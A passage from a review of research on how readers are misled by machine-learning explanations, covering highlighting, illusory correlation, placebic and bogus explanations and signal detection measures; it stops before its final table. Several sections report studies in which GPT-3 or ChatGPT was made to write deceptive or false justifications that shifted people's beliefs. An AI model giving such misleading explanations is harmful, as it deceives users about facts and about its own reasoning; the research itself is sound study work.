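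Pesenti and colleagues conclude that order effects are not a significant problem for this kind of learning. They note that participants in the 2021 study chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system's outputs, whereas their own participants saw a fixed sequence and could correct every box. The task may matter too, because someone who can see the face can place the box without having an opinion of the classifier. The order effect appeared where the face was hard to find. A loan officer can't look at an application and see whether the applicant will repay, so order effects may not be as small in lending.

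### Readers who barely look

An explanation can't do much to narrow what readers consider if they hardly read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion and then made a final choice. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 saw only the suggestion. The others also saw feature attributions, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

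In 44.8 per cent of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this second step. In one explanation, the researchers had also hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. That figure overstates how often people neglected the explanations, because the instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI system agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally took about half as long when the system agreed with them as when it disagreed.

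Spending longer on an explanation didn't necessarily help. People took four times as long with the text as with no explanation, and about three times as long with the bar chart. They were also more likely to change their minds with either format. But when people without AI experience read the text and the system's answer differed from their own, they switched to it in 77 per cent of cases where it was right and 73 per cent where it was wrong.

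Schuff and colleagues asked about one word after another, so their participants had to look at the colours. A busy officer who agrees with the model may never notice which words are red. If so, the distortions found in the highlighting studies would matter mainly when the officer and the model disagree.

### Good use of a cue or too much weight?

Highlighting is meant to change how people weigh information. If an officer has been underestimating the importance of debt, a map that draws attention to debt can correct the mistake. To distinguish this correction from a focusing effect, an experiment needs to measure how much weight people give each fact and compare that with the weight it deserves.

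Suppose a lender's records show that each extra 10,000 euros of debt lowers the chance of repayment by 4 percentage points, and each extra 10,000 euros of income raises it by 3. Officers estimate the chance of repayment for many applications in which debt and income vary independently, so the researcher can calculate how much each fact changes their estimates. The table shows some possible results:

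| | Effect of 10,000 euros more debt | Effect of 10,000 euros more income |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's records | −4 | +3 |
| Officers without a map | −1 | +3 |
| Map leads to better use of debt | −4 | +3 |
| Map leads to overweighting of debt | −9 | +3 |
| Map leads to neglect of income | −4 | 0 |

A researcher who measured only the weight of debt would see it rise in each of the last three rows but couldn't tell the good result from the bad ones. The test therefore has to include facts that the map leaves white, and it needs an independent standard. Schkade and Kahneman could show that the students were wrong about California because they had also asked people who lived there.

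The right standard depends on the officers' task. If they have to predict the model's score, the researcher can find the right weights by changing the debt and running the model again. If they have to predict repayment, the weights must come from whether borrowers actually repaid. If they also see the score, the standard is how much the debt helps predict repayment beyond what the score already includes. That may be close to nothing, so even a weight of −4 could count the debt twice.

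A researcher can isolate the effect of the colour by highlighting one fact, chosen at random for each officer, from a set of facts with equal attributions. If officers give the highlighted fact more weight, its content can't be the reason. The test also needs enough applications in which the debt and the rest of the file support different decisions, because an officer who looks only at the debt will be right whenever the debt alone indicates the correct decision.

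## Do readers see relations that are not there?

A loan officer who uses a model for a year may read thousands of explanations. Each one covers a single application, but over time the officer forms a general idea of what the model responds to. That idea can be wrong even if the officer reads every chart correctly, because some cases are easier to remember than others. In the earlier example, an officer remembered two self-employed applicants with long debt bars and concluded that the model gave self-employed people lower scores. The classic experiments on this kind of illusory correlation involved people whose job was to interpret evidence about patients.

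### Drawings and inkblots

Loren Chapman's 1967 definition of illusory correlation also includes relations that run in the opposite direction from the one people report. *Illusory Correlation* (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) describes two studies he ran with Jean Chapman. In the first, also from 1967, clinical psychologists listed the features of patients' drawings of people that they regarded as signs of particular symptoms or traits. Of these clinicians, 91 per cent took unusual eyes as a sign of suspiciousness, and 82 per cent took a large or emphasised head as a sign of intelligence. Many earlier studies had contradicted such links.

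The Chapmans then showed students drawings, each with two statements about the person who drew it, such as that he was suspicious of others or worried about his manliness. The researchers had paired statements and drawings at random, so no feature of the drawings was related to any symptom. The students still reported the same signs as the clinicians, linking unusual eyes to suspiciousness and broad shoulders to worries about manliness. Both groups were probably relying on associations they already had, since most people readily connect suspicion with staring eyes.

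The second study, from 1969, used the Rorschach test, in which patients say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians named the answers they took as signs of homosexuality, which American psychiatry then classified as a disorder. Most chose answers with an obvious association, such as feminine clothing. Students who saw answers and descriptions with no statistical relation between them reported the same signs. People also missed valid signs that had no such obvious association, so expectations can hide real relations as well as create false ones. The paper's title calls illusory correlation an obstacle to using valid signs.

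Training doesn't necessarily stop people from seeing relations that are not there. Dowling and Graham (1976) ran a similar experiment with the scales of a widely used personality questionnaire and ten descriptions of behaviour. Their materials contained no relation between the two, but undergraduates reported relations for six of the ten descriptions. Graduate students who had taken a course on the questionnaire reported them for nine.

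People who read machine explanations also have expectations. A loan officer who believes that debt makes people default will easily remember refusals where the explanation showed a long bar for debt and may not notice that the model also takes off points for applications sent after midnight.

### Two rare things together

Hamilton and Gifford (1976) produced an illusory correlation between things that people had no reason to connect. Participants read 39 statements, each describing something that a member of Group A or Group B had done:

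| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable behaviour | 18 | 9 |
| Undesirable behaviour | 8 | 4 |

In each group, 69 per cent of the behaviour was desirable, yet participants overestimated how much of the undesirable behaviour came from Group B. The usual explanation is that members of Group B and undesirable behaviour were both rare, so undesirable behaviour by a Group B member stood out.

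Another possible explanation is that people had less evidence about Group B. Suppose they start by assuming that half of any group's behaviour is desirable, and give this assumption as much weight as ten statements. They would then estimate that 64 per cent of Group A's behaviour is desirable, (18 + 5) / (26 + 10), but only 61 per cent of Group B's, (9 + 5) / (13 + 10). Someone who reasons this way could therefore think slightly worse of Group B without paying special attention to rare pairs.

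The effect also depends on how the groups are labelled and how many statements people have seen. Berndsen and colleagues (1999) found it more readily when the groups were called A and B than when they were described as students who had graduated in 1993 and 1994, possibly because the letters lead people to look for a difference. Murphy and colleagues (2011) found that it was absent at first, appeared as people saw more statements and then disappeared. A loan officer with long experience may therefore be less prone to this form of the error, although experience did not protect the clinicians from the form that starts with an expectation.

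If few applicants are self-employed and the model refuses few applications, a refused self-employed applicant is unusual in two ways. An officer might remember such a case for that reason alone.

### Why a gallery of flagged cases misleads

A reader needs four numbers to find out whether two things are related. Suppose a bank's model flags messages that may come from fraudsters, and a saliency map highlights the words that contributed most to the score, without showing whether they raised or lowered it. Of 100 messages, 80 contain the word "urgent", and the map highlights it in all 80.

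| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent" highlighted | 48 | 32 |
| "Urgent" absent | 12 | 8 |

The standard measure of *contingency* is the probability of the outcome when the cue is present minus its probability when the cue is absent:

$$\Delta P=P(\text{flag}\mid\text{word})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{no word})=\frac{48}{48+32}-\frac{12}{12+8}=0.6-0.6=0$$

The model flags 60 per cent of messages that contain "urgent" and 60 per cent of messages that don't, so the word doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will flag a message.

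A bank might show its staff a gallery of flagged messages to explain how the model works. Staff would see "urgent" highlighted in 48 of 60 messages (80 per cent) and would probably conclude that the word is a major reason for flagging. A gallery of unflagged messages would correct this, because the word is also highlighted in 32 of 40 of those (80 per cent).

The gallery of flagged messages would look exactly the same if the word had a strong relation with flagging in either direction. All that changes is how many of the 40 unflagged messages contain it:

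| Unflagged messages with "urgent" | Flagged when the word is present | Flagged when it is absent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 40 | 85.7% | 27.3% | +58.4 points |
| 32 of 40 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 0 |
| 40 of 40 | 54.5% | 100.0% | −45.5 points |

People may make the same mistake even when they have seen all 100 messages. According to Watts and colleagues, people judge a relation mainly by the cases in which both things happened. Those cases are memorable and fit what people expect, but it is hard to remember something that didn't happen, such as an ordinary message without "urgent" that the model let through.

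Watts and colleagues don't know of any research that tried to reduce illusory correlation by teaching people about the bias, an approach that has mostly failed with other biases, such as hindsight. But they cite a 2011 experiment in which people who understood the conditions that lead to this error were less prone to it. With machine explanations, the software can do much to reduce the error by displaying the whole table.

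If the 100 messages are a random sample from a much larger number, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference in the whole table is about 24 points either way, mostly because only 20 messages lack the word. Even a difference of zero wouldn't prove that the model ignores "urgent". The word may raise the score in some messages and lower it in others, or raise it in messages that would otherwise have scored unusually low. To find out, the bank has to delete the word and run the model again.

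### Top examples inside a neural network

Researchers who study neural networks often make this kind of gallery themselves. A *neuron* is a unit that produces a number, its activation, for every input. To work out what a neuron responds to, researchers collect the inputs that produce its highest activations and look for something those inputs share.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes this problem in BERT, a language model from Google. The sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in one dataset seemed to share a simple concept, but those from another dataset suggested a different one. A researcher who had used only one dataset would have had a convincing interpretation and no sign that it was incomplete. This happens partly because any one dataset covers only a narrow range of possible sentences. The paper recommends testing an interpretation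 on several datasets.

Top examples can also hide a real relation. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In about 60 per cent of the training images, they positioned the shape according to its class, with squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. The network's internal representations showed that it had learned something about position as well as shape.

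The researchers then ranked images by the network's score for "square". The top six were all large squares, and their positions did not reveal the bias. A person who saw only these would probably think that the network recognised large squares and had no bias. Six images from the middle of the ranking, where the score was close to zero, were more informative. Three of them weren't squares but were on the left, the side that the network associated with squares. The six also included squares that were not on the left.

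An image with an unmistakable shape already gets the highest possible score, so position can add little. Position can make more of a difference when the shape gives a weak signal.

O'Mahony and colleagues had created the bias themselves, so they knew what to look for when they judged the images by eye. They didn't test whether other people would discover it from the middle images. With only six images in each group, someone who didn't know about the bias could easily have missed it or seen a pattern that wasn't there.

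### Rules and their percentages

Some software explains a model with rules, such as "if a message contains 'urgent', flag it", and usually gives two numbers with each rule. *Confidence* is how often the rule is right when its condition is met, here in 48 of 80 cases, or 60 per cent. *Support* is the share of all cases that both meet the condition and have the predicted outcome, here 48 of 100.

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) discusses twenty biases that could affect people who read such rules. Illusory correlation isn't one of them, but several could contribute to it. The closest is *confusion of the inverse*, mistaking the probability of the outcome given the condition for the probability of the condition given the outcome. In the fraud example, 60 per cent of messages with "urgent" are flagged, but 80 per cent of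 flagged messages contain "urgent". A person who confuses the two will think the rule is more reliable than it is.

*Base-rate neglect* is ignoring how common something is. A reader may be impressed by a rule with 60 per cent confidence even if the model flags 60 per cent of all messages, so that meeting the rule's condition makes a flag no more likely.

A third bias is insensitivity to sample size. Kliegr and colleagues compare two rules about films. The first predicts a good rating for English-language films from 2006, with 80 per cent confidence and 10 per cent support. The second predicts a good rating for films from 2006 by a particular director, with 90 per cent confidence and 1 per cent support. In a collection of 1,000 films, the second rule would be based on about eleven films, ten of them good. One more bad film would reduce its confidence to 83 per cent but would hardly change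 the confidence of the first rule.

The evidence for these biases comes almost entirely from psychology experiments unrelated to machine learning. For example, Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether a large or a small hospital would have more days on which over 60 per cent of newborns were boys. Only 22 per cent gave the right answer, the small hospital. Someone who gets this wrong could plausibly also put too much faith in the rule about the director, but this is an extrapolation. Kliegr and colleagues acknowledge that they are applying results from another field, and that researchers still need to test them on machine learning.

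The same caution applies to their remedies. They recommend showing counts instead of percentages, because people in psychology experiments make fewer mistakes with counts. For illusory correlation, the software would also need to count the cases that don't meet the condition. From "The model flagged 48 of the 80 messages with 'urgent' and 12 of the 20 without it", readers could work out that the rate is 60% in both groups.

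### The missing direct test

None of the research described here directly tests illusory correlation in people reading machine explanations. Such a test would have people read a series of explanations, then estimate the relation between a feature and the model's output, which the experimenters would already know. The Chapmans tested people, as did Hamilton and Gifford, but neither pair used machine explanations. O'Mahony and colleagues examined a model without testing readers, and Kliegr and colleagues reviewed experiments on other topics.

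The closest evidence comes from Schuff and colleagues' study, in which words had random colours. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) point out in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* that participants made up reasons why the highlighted words were predictive. This shows how easily people can account for a relation that doesn't exist. But the participants believed that the colours came from a model, so they were explaining a relation they had been led to believe in rather than inferring a false one from a series of cases.

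The fraud example could serve as a direct test. Participants would see all 100 messages, one at a time, with the highlighting and the model's decision. They would then estimate how many of the 80 messages with "urgent" the model had flagged, and how many of the 20 without it. The right answers are 48 and 12. If people's estimates imply a higher rate for messages with "urgent", they have seen a relation that isn't in the data.

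A second group would see the same pattern with "Thursday" in place of "urgent". If only the first group reported a relation, the cause would be people's expectations about fraud, as in the Chapmans' experiments. If both groups did, often seeing the word and the flag together might be enough to make people report a relation. Asking people beforehand what they expected would help to control for prior belief. A third group could see only the 60 flagged messages, to measure how much worse a gallery makes the problem.

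### When a prediction sounds like a cause

Readers can also recognise a real correlation but misunderstand what it means, which is a related error and not an illusory correlation. Counterfactual explanations could encourage this error, because people often use statements about what would have happened to talk about causes.

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in two experiments with a total of 364 people. Participants advised a friend who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse. A degree may well raise a person's salary, whereas a penthouse is more likely to result from a high one.

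The first experiment had 93 participants in three groups. One group was told nothing about AI. Another was told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. The third also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Everyone rated each factor from 0 to 100 on how strongly they expected people with it to earn more, and on how strongly they would recommend it to Tom as a way to raise his salary.

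People who read the counterfactual explanations recommended the factors more strongly than either of the other groups (p < 0.001 for both comparisons), but their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction (p = 0.36). The explanations therefore seem to have changed what people thought would raise a salary, without making them think that the factors were better at predicting one. The stronger recommendations came from the seven factors other than the degree and the employment sector. Recommendations for those two were already high without any explanation, which left little room for an increase.

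In the second experiment, with 271 participants, some people also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause it, and that the explanations were about correlations too. Among people who saw the counterfactual explanations, those who read the note recommended the factors less strongly than those who didn't (p = 0.01). Their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction.

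The warning worked, but it may not have removed the error completely. It brought people's recommendations back to the level seen with the prediction alone, which was already higher than when people heard nothing about AI (p = 0.02). Each group had only about 45 people, too few to rule out a small remaining effect. Participants also got a reminder of the warning before they answered the questions, and they could probably guess what answer the researchers wanted. A warning in small print under a real explanation might have much less effect.

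Tešić and Hahn wrote the explanations themselves instead of taking them from a working model. This let them include the office plant, but a real system might never produce anything so odd. They expect a larger effect on topics that people know less about, where common sense gives less protection, but they haven't tested this.

The loan applicant's counterfactual is likewise a claim about the model. It doesn't mean that people who pay off 8,000 euros of debt become more reliable borrowers.

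### True relations that look false

People can also reject a relation that does exist. Qu and colleagues studied models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The word "problems" indicated a positive review, because customers wrote phrases such as "no more problems". "Fit" indicated a negative one, because people tend to mention the fit of a car part when it doesn't fit. Both relations also held in reviews the models hadn't seen in training.

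Each of the 300 participants judged four words that the researchers expected to be puzzling. They decided whether each word was a sign of a positive or a negative review, and whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the second question was always yes. Without help, people got the first question right 50 per cent of the time and both questions right 25 per cent of the time, the same rates as guessing. Because the researchers chose puzzling words on purpose, these figures don't measure how often people miss true relations in general.

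Other participants had help from one or two tools. A pie chart showed what share of the reviews containing the word were positive, a list of examples gave 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing it, and a third tool listed typical phrases, such as "without any problems".

The pie chart made people significantly more accurate on both questions, but they didn't find it more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than having no tool, and their confidence didn't rise. In a test based on ratings, it would have looked like a failure. The chart practically gave away the answer to the first question, so this tests whether people accept a surprising statistic, not whether they can discover it.

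The examples, by contrast, helped people think of situations in which customers might use a word, but didn't make them significantly better at telling whether it was positive or negative. Because the list always contained 25 positive and 25 negative reviews, it couldn't show which kind was more common. A pie chart of the reviews containing the word was enough here because exactly half of all the training reviews were positive, so a word that appeared mostly in positive reviews had to be related to positive opinions. In the fraud example, the model flags 60 per cent of all messages, so a chart showing that it flags 60 per cent of those with "urgent" could mislead anyone who assumed the usual rate was half.

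People did best when they saw the pie chart with examples or phrases from the reviews. They were more accurate, and they rated the tools as more helpful and the AI system as more trustworthy. The chart showed that the relation existed, and the reviews gave people a reason to believe it. But the reviews could be just as persuasive without the chart, because it is easy to find a few phrases in which "problems" means something good, whichever way the relation goes.

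### Would a language model judge better?

A developer might try to avoid these mistakes by having a language model evaluate explanations. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks, none of which involved machine explanations. Each task had 100 human participants, and the researchers collected about 100 answers from every model.

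In the first task, which used the same numbers as Hamilton and Gifford's experiment, participants read 39 statements about two communities of animals and picked a teammate from one of the communities. In the second, they read 24 statements about a large company and 12 about a small one, and chose which company to invest in. Two thirds of the statements about each company were positive. In the third, they read about events that might be connected, such as a surge in a coworker's emails before a promotion decision, and rated the connection from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain".

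| | People | Average of nine models | Neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the smaller community | 46% | 15% | 50% |
| Chose the smaller company | 40% | 31% | 50% |
| Rating of the connection | 4.34 | 5.37 | 4 |

People's choice of community didn't differ significantly from an even split, and their preference for the larger company was only just significant. The models generally chose the larger group in both tasks, but Gemma-2-9b chose the smaller company 66 per cent of the time.

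Mai and colleagues conclude that most of the models are more prone to illusory patterns than people. The two choice tasks are weak evidence for this, because participants never estimated how often either group behaved well. The cautious calculation used earlier gives a slightly higher estimate of good behaviour for the larger community, 64 per cent against 61, only because there is more evidence about it. Anyone who reasoned this way would choose the larger community every time. Asking one model 100 times also differs from asking 100 people, because a model with a slight but steady preference can give the same answer nearly every time, which makes the preference look much stronger than it is.

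The researchers tried to rule out such explanations by giving the smaller group a better record, and four of the models still mostly chose the larger one. But the smaller group's advantage was only about three percentage points, so the cautious calculation still favours the larger group, 62 per cent to 61. When the groups had equally many statements and differed more clearly in quality, the models usually preferred the better group.

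The ratings in the third task are more informative. Four models gave average ratings between 2.5 and 2.7 when the evidence contradicted a connection, and between 6.6 and 7 when it directly supported one, so they responded to evidence. With ambiguous evidence, the same models gave average ratings from 4.58 to 6.24, all above the human average of 4.34. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The newest of the nine models tested was GPT-5.2, so current models may behave differently.

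If this result extends to machine explanations, a model acting as an evaluator might accept a causal explanation on weaker evidence than a person would. Language models can predict some human judgements well. Qu and colleagues used an older model, BART, to predict whether people would find a word positive or negative, and its predictions correlated at 0.91 with their participants' judgements. But people largely agree on the meaning of a single word, and a model can learn it from ordinary text. Judging whether two things are related across many cases is a different task, and a developer would need to compare the model with people on that task before using the model in their place.

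## Can an experiment tell persuasion from quality?

People who fill gaps with a story, respond to wording or look only at the sentence marked in red may accept a model's output without learning much from the explanation. If this happens often, people should accept outputs with empty or false explanations almost as often as outputs with true ones. Researchers can test this by varying whether the explanation is true and recording whether people accept the output, but few used to. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 experiments from 2015 to 2019. Seventeen included explanations, and only two varied how faithful the explanations were.

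### Reasons with nothing in them

A *placebic explanation* is a text or picture that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model's reasons. The term comes from a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let her go first. When she had only a few pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if she gave no reason and 94 per cent agreed if she said she was in a rush. When her reason was "because I have to make copies", 93 per cent agreed, even though this added no information, since everyone at a copying machine has to make copies.

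*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect with a meal-planning app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, planned a diet for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. One group got no explanations. Another got placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details because "they are necessary for the algorithm". The third group read that the app used her age, weight and height to work out her calorie needs, and also saw how certain the app was.

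Four people chose the salad in each group that received an explanation, and nobody chose it in the group that received none. The median answer was 4 out of 5 on four of the five questions about trust with either kind of explanation. It was 3 on all but one question when there was no explanation.

With ten people in each group, a difference of four could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.09). The placebic text also had some content, since it promised that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise rather than to the mere presence of a reason.

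Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing new explanations with placebic ones as well as with none, because otherwise an experimenter can't tell whether the content made the difference. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) describes an experiment with such a control, run with 796 crowd workers. Participants saw ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, and chose the model in each pair that they expected to be more accurate. In each pair, one model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all from New York, so the New York model was always the right answer.

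Bar charts showed which features mattered most to each model. For some participants the bars came from SHAP or from one of two kinds of simple regression, called ridge and lasso. For others, the software had drawn the numbers at random. About half the participants saw data with 19 numerical features (the "dense" version), and the rest saw data with eight additional features, mostly categories (the "sparse" version). The table shows the percentage of correct choices:

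| Source of the bars | Dense data | Sparse data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge regression | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso regression | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

On the sparse data, people with SHAP charts scored almost 20 points above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. People with random bars scored 60.2 per cent on the same data, so the content of the SHAP chart accounts for only about nine points of that gain. Without the random bars as a placebo, the researchers might have credited SHAP with the whole gain. The screen also showed each model's error on the listing. Anyone who always chose the model with the smaller error would have been right on six of the ten sparse pairs and five of the ten dense ones. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with random bars did this, although the instructions warned against it.

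Ridge regression did 13.5 points worse than random bars on the sparse data. Real bars may have distracted people from the error figures, but the experiment wasn't designed to test that. Dinu and colleagues also point out that their task was narrow, since it measured whether novices can pick the better of two models, which is different from deciding whether to accept a particular prediction.

A placebo can also show that readers' satisfaction is a poor guide to what they learn. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen report that people did significantly better on chess puzzle tests after explanations they could act on than after placebo explanations. Lukassen and colleagues report that the same researchers found people were equally satisfied with both.

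### Prose about the wrong week

Lukassen and colleagues also used a placebo in their experiments with electricity forecasts. Language models again stood in for lay readers, so the results are not evidence about people. The two models made 2,730 judgements across five tasks. In the placebo task, they again estimated the size of a forecast's error from the numbers. They saw the numbers alone, with prose about that forecast, or with prose about a different week's forecast, which served as the placebo.

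| | Correct error range | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No prose | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Prose about this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Prose about another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of prose made the judges significantly more accurate. They were slightly more confident with either kind, and Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever its content. That is plausible but not certain. Compared with no prose, the increase was clear for the right text (p = 0.002) and borderline for the wrong text (p = 0.051). The wrong text also had content that could affect the judges. It described another week, so it made claims that were false for this one, and a judge could have noticed this by comparing them with the numbers.

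The prose produced no significant gain in accuracy on any task. When the judges predicted how changing a forecast's inputs would change the forecast, they were right 57.9 per cent of the time with prose and 53.3 per cent without. When they judged a new forecast after studying five worked examples, the figures were 40.5 and 36.4 per cent. Their confidence didn't rise in either of these tasks. The margins of error were wide enough to include a useful gain in accuracy, so the experiments didn't rule one out.

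### False reasons

Readers can spot a false explanation, but an empty one gives them nothing to disagree with. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested false explanations on 589 people and collected 11,780 observations. Participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then change their ratings.

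Some participants received only a verdict, such as "This is false". Others also received reasons, which the researchers generated by having GPT-3 complete "This is false because" or "This is true because". Honest explanations supported the right verdict, and deceptive ones supported the wrong verdict. Every participant received both right and wrong verdicts.

For news headlines, a wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. This is good evidence that the explanations persuaded people, because the comparison group also received wrong verdicts.

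Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This comparison is less convincing because the researchers hadn't planned it in advance and the scale may have favoured deception. Someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If most people's first ratings were roughly right, deceptive explanations had more room to change them.

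Faulty logic made some of the deception less effective. The researchers called an explanation invalid when its claims, even if true, wouldn't establish the verdict. For example, vaccine factories may emit some carbon, but this doesn't make them the leading cause of climate change. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after invalid deceptive explanations than after valid ones (p = 0.02). For true headlines, where the deception was to call the headline false, belief was also lower after invalid explanations, by 0.31 points (p = 0.13). That difference isn't significant, but it points towards invalid arguments being more persuasive there. The result for false headlines therefore needs replication, especially since the experiment used only 28 headlines.

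People who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly more or less affected by deceptive explanations.

GPT-3's texts made false claims about the news but didn't describe how a model had reached its verdict. The experiment therefore shows how well false reasons persuade, but not how people respond to an unfaithful account of a model. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) studied that response in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, two years before their experiment on students who might drop out. They gave 80 people the lyrics and 20 seconds of music from ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, and asked whether each song had come first or last. Participants then saw predictions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had arranged them so that half were right.

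Half the participants also read what the researchers call *bogus explanations*, which sound plausible but have no basis in the model's workings. To make these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and had ChatGPT justify the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

The abstract states that fewer people followed the AI's suggestions when they had these explanations. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without, but this difference could easily be due to chance. On average, people in both groups switched in 8 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. People with explanations reported slightly more trust in the system, though only 31 participants completed the questionnaire on trust.

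Some of the bogus explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI system supposedly had no information about it. No participant mentioned this. The false explanations therefore went undetected but persuaded no one, whereas those in the news experiment did persuade people. One possible reason is that most people have an opinion about a song but can't check a news headline from memory. The news experiment also used a slider, which can record small changes of mind that a choice between first and last would miss.

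### Crossing advice with explanation

In the news experiment, a deceptive explanation always came with a wrong verdict. A loan officer may also see a correct refusal with an explanation that gives the wrong reason, or a wrong refusal with an explanation that correctly describes the model's mistake. A crossed design includes all four combinations of right and wrong outputs with right and wrong explanations, so researchers can measure their effects separately. If right explanations lead people to accept more right outputs and fewer wrong ones, they help people tell the two apart, but if people accept more of both, the explanations are persuasive.

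An early experiment, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), paired classifiers of 97, 76 and 3 per cent accuracy with faithful, random or no explanations. Explanations never increased people's reported trust, and they reduced trust in the best classifier. In their behaviour, however, people followed the system most readily when the 76 per cent classifier had faithful explanations, and resisted it most when the same classifier had random ones. With the worst classifier, the explanations made no difference.

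Morrison et al. (2023) found in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* that imperfect explanations affected how much people relied on an AI system and how well they performed with it. The person's expertise also mattered. Spitzer et al. (2025) report the same two effects in *Imperfections of XAI*, a study of 136 people, and add that cognitive style influences how people decide with different forms of explanation. The papers share authors and have the same number of participants, so they may describe the same people and shouldn't count as two independent results.

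Poor explanations can also make people reject a good system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Even a faithful explanation would have this effect if the classifier relied on strange parts of the image.

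Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, varied whether the answers were right and where the explanations came from, but not whether the explanations were true. They gave 136 people questions about short texts, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The text gives the answer as "Khagan", but the model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The saliency map highlighted the words stating that he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty. Those words are in the text, so a reader in a hurry could take them as confirmation.

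Participants saw either no explanation or one of several kinds. Some were passages that people had highlighted or sentences they had written, some came from attribution methods, and the rest came from ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT to explain why the given answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

People found human highlighting more helpful than machine highlighting, but no kind of explanation significantly changed how well they judged the answers. Participants who trusted the AI more or were more satisfied with its explanations tended to do worse. Highlighting from one attribution method, integrated gradients, got the lowest ratings, yet the people who saw it had the highest average score.

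An explanation that helps people accept a right answer can also help them accept a wrong one, which Pafla and colleagues call the dilemma of AI errors. They acknowledge that their design may have contributed to the result. When half the answers are wrong, anyone who trusts the model will make many mistakes. If the model had been right nine times in ten, the trusting participants might have done best.

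### Two numbers instead of one

To remove this dependence on the model's accuracy, researchers need to separate *sensitivity*, how well people tell right outputs from wrong ones, from *response bias*, how readily they accept any output. Both affect the number of correct decisions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide a change in response bias.

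Both quantities come from signal detection theory. Suppose a loan officer has an impression of how likely each output is to be correct. This impression is stronger on average for correct outputs, but it is stronger for some wrong outputs than for some correct ones. The officer accepts every output for which the impression exceeds a personal threshold.

In the simplest version, the impressions from right and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. The response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the officer accepts outputs readily, and a positive c means the officer is cautious.

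Let H be the share of right outputs that the officer accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Placing the averages at d′/2 and −d′/2 gives

$$z(H)=\frac{d'}{2}-c,\qquad z(F)=-\frac{d'}{2}-c$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the sensitivity, and adding them gives the bias:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\frac{z(H)+z(F)}{2}$$

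Suppose three groups of loan officers judge the same outputs. One has no explanations, one has persuasive explanations and one has informative explanations. The acceptance rates below are invented:

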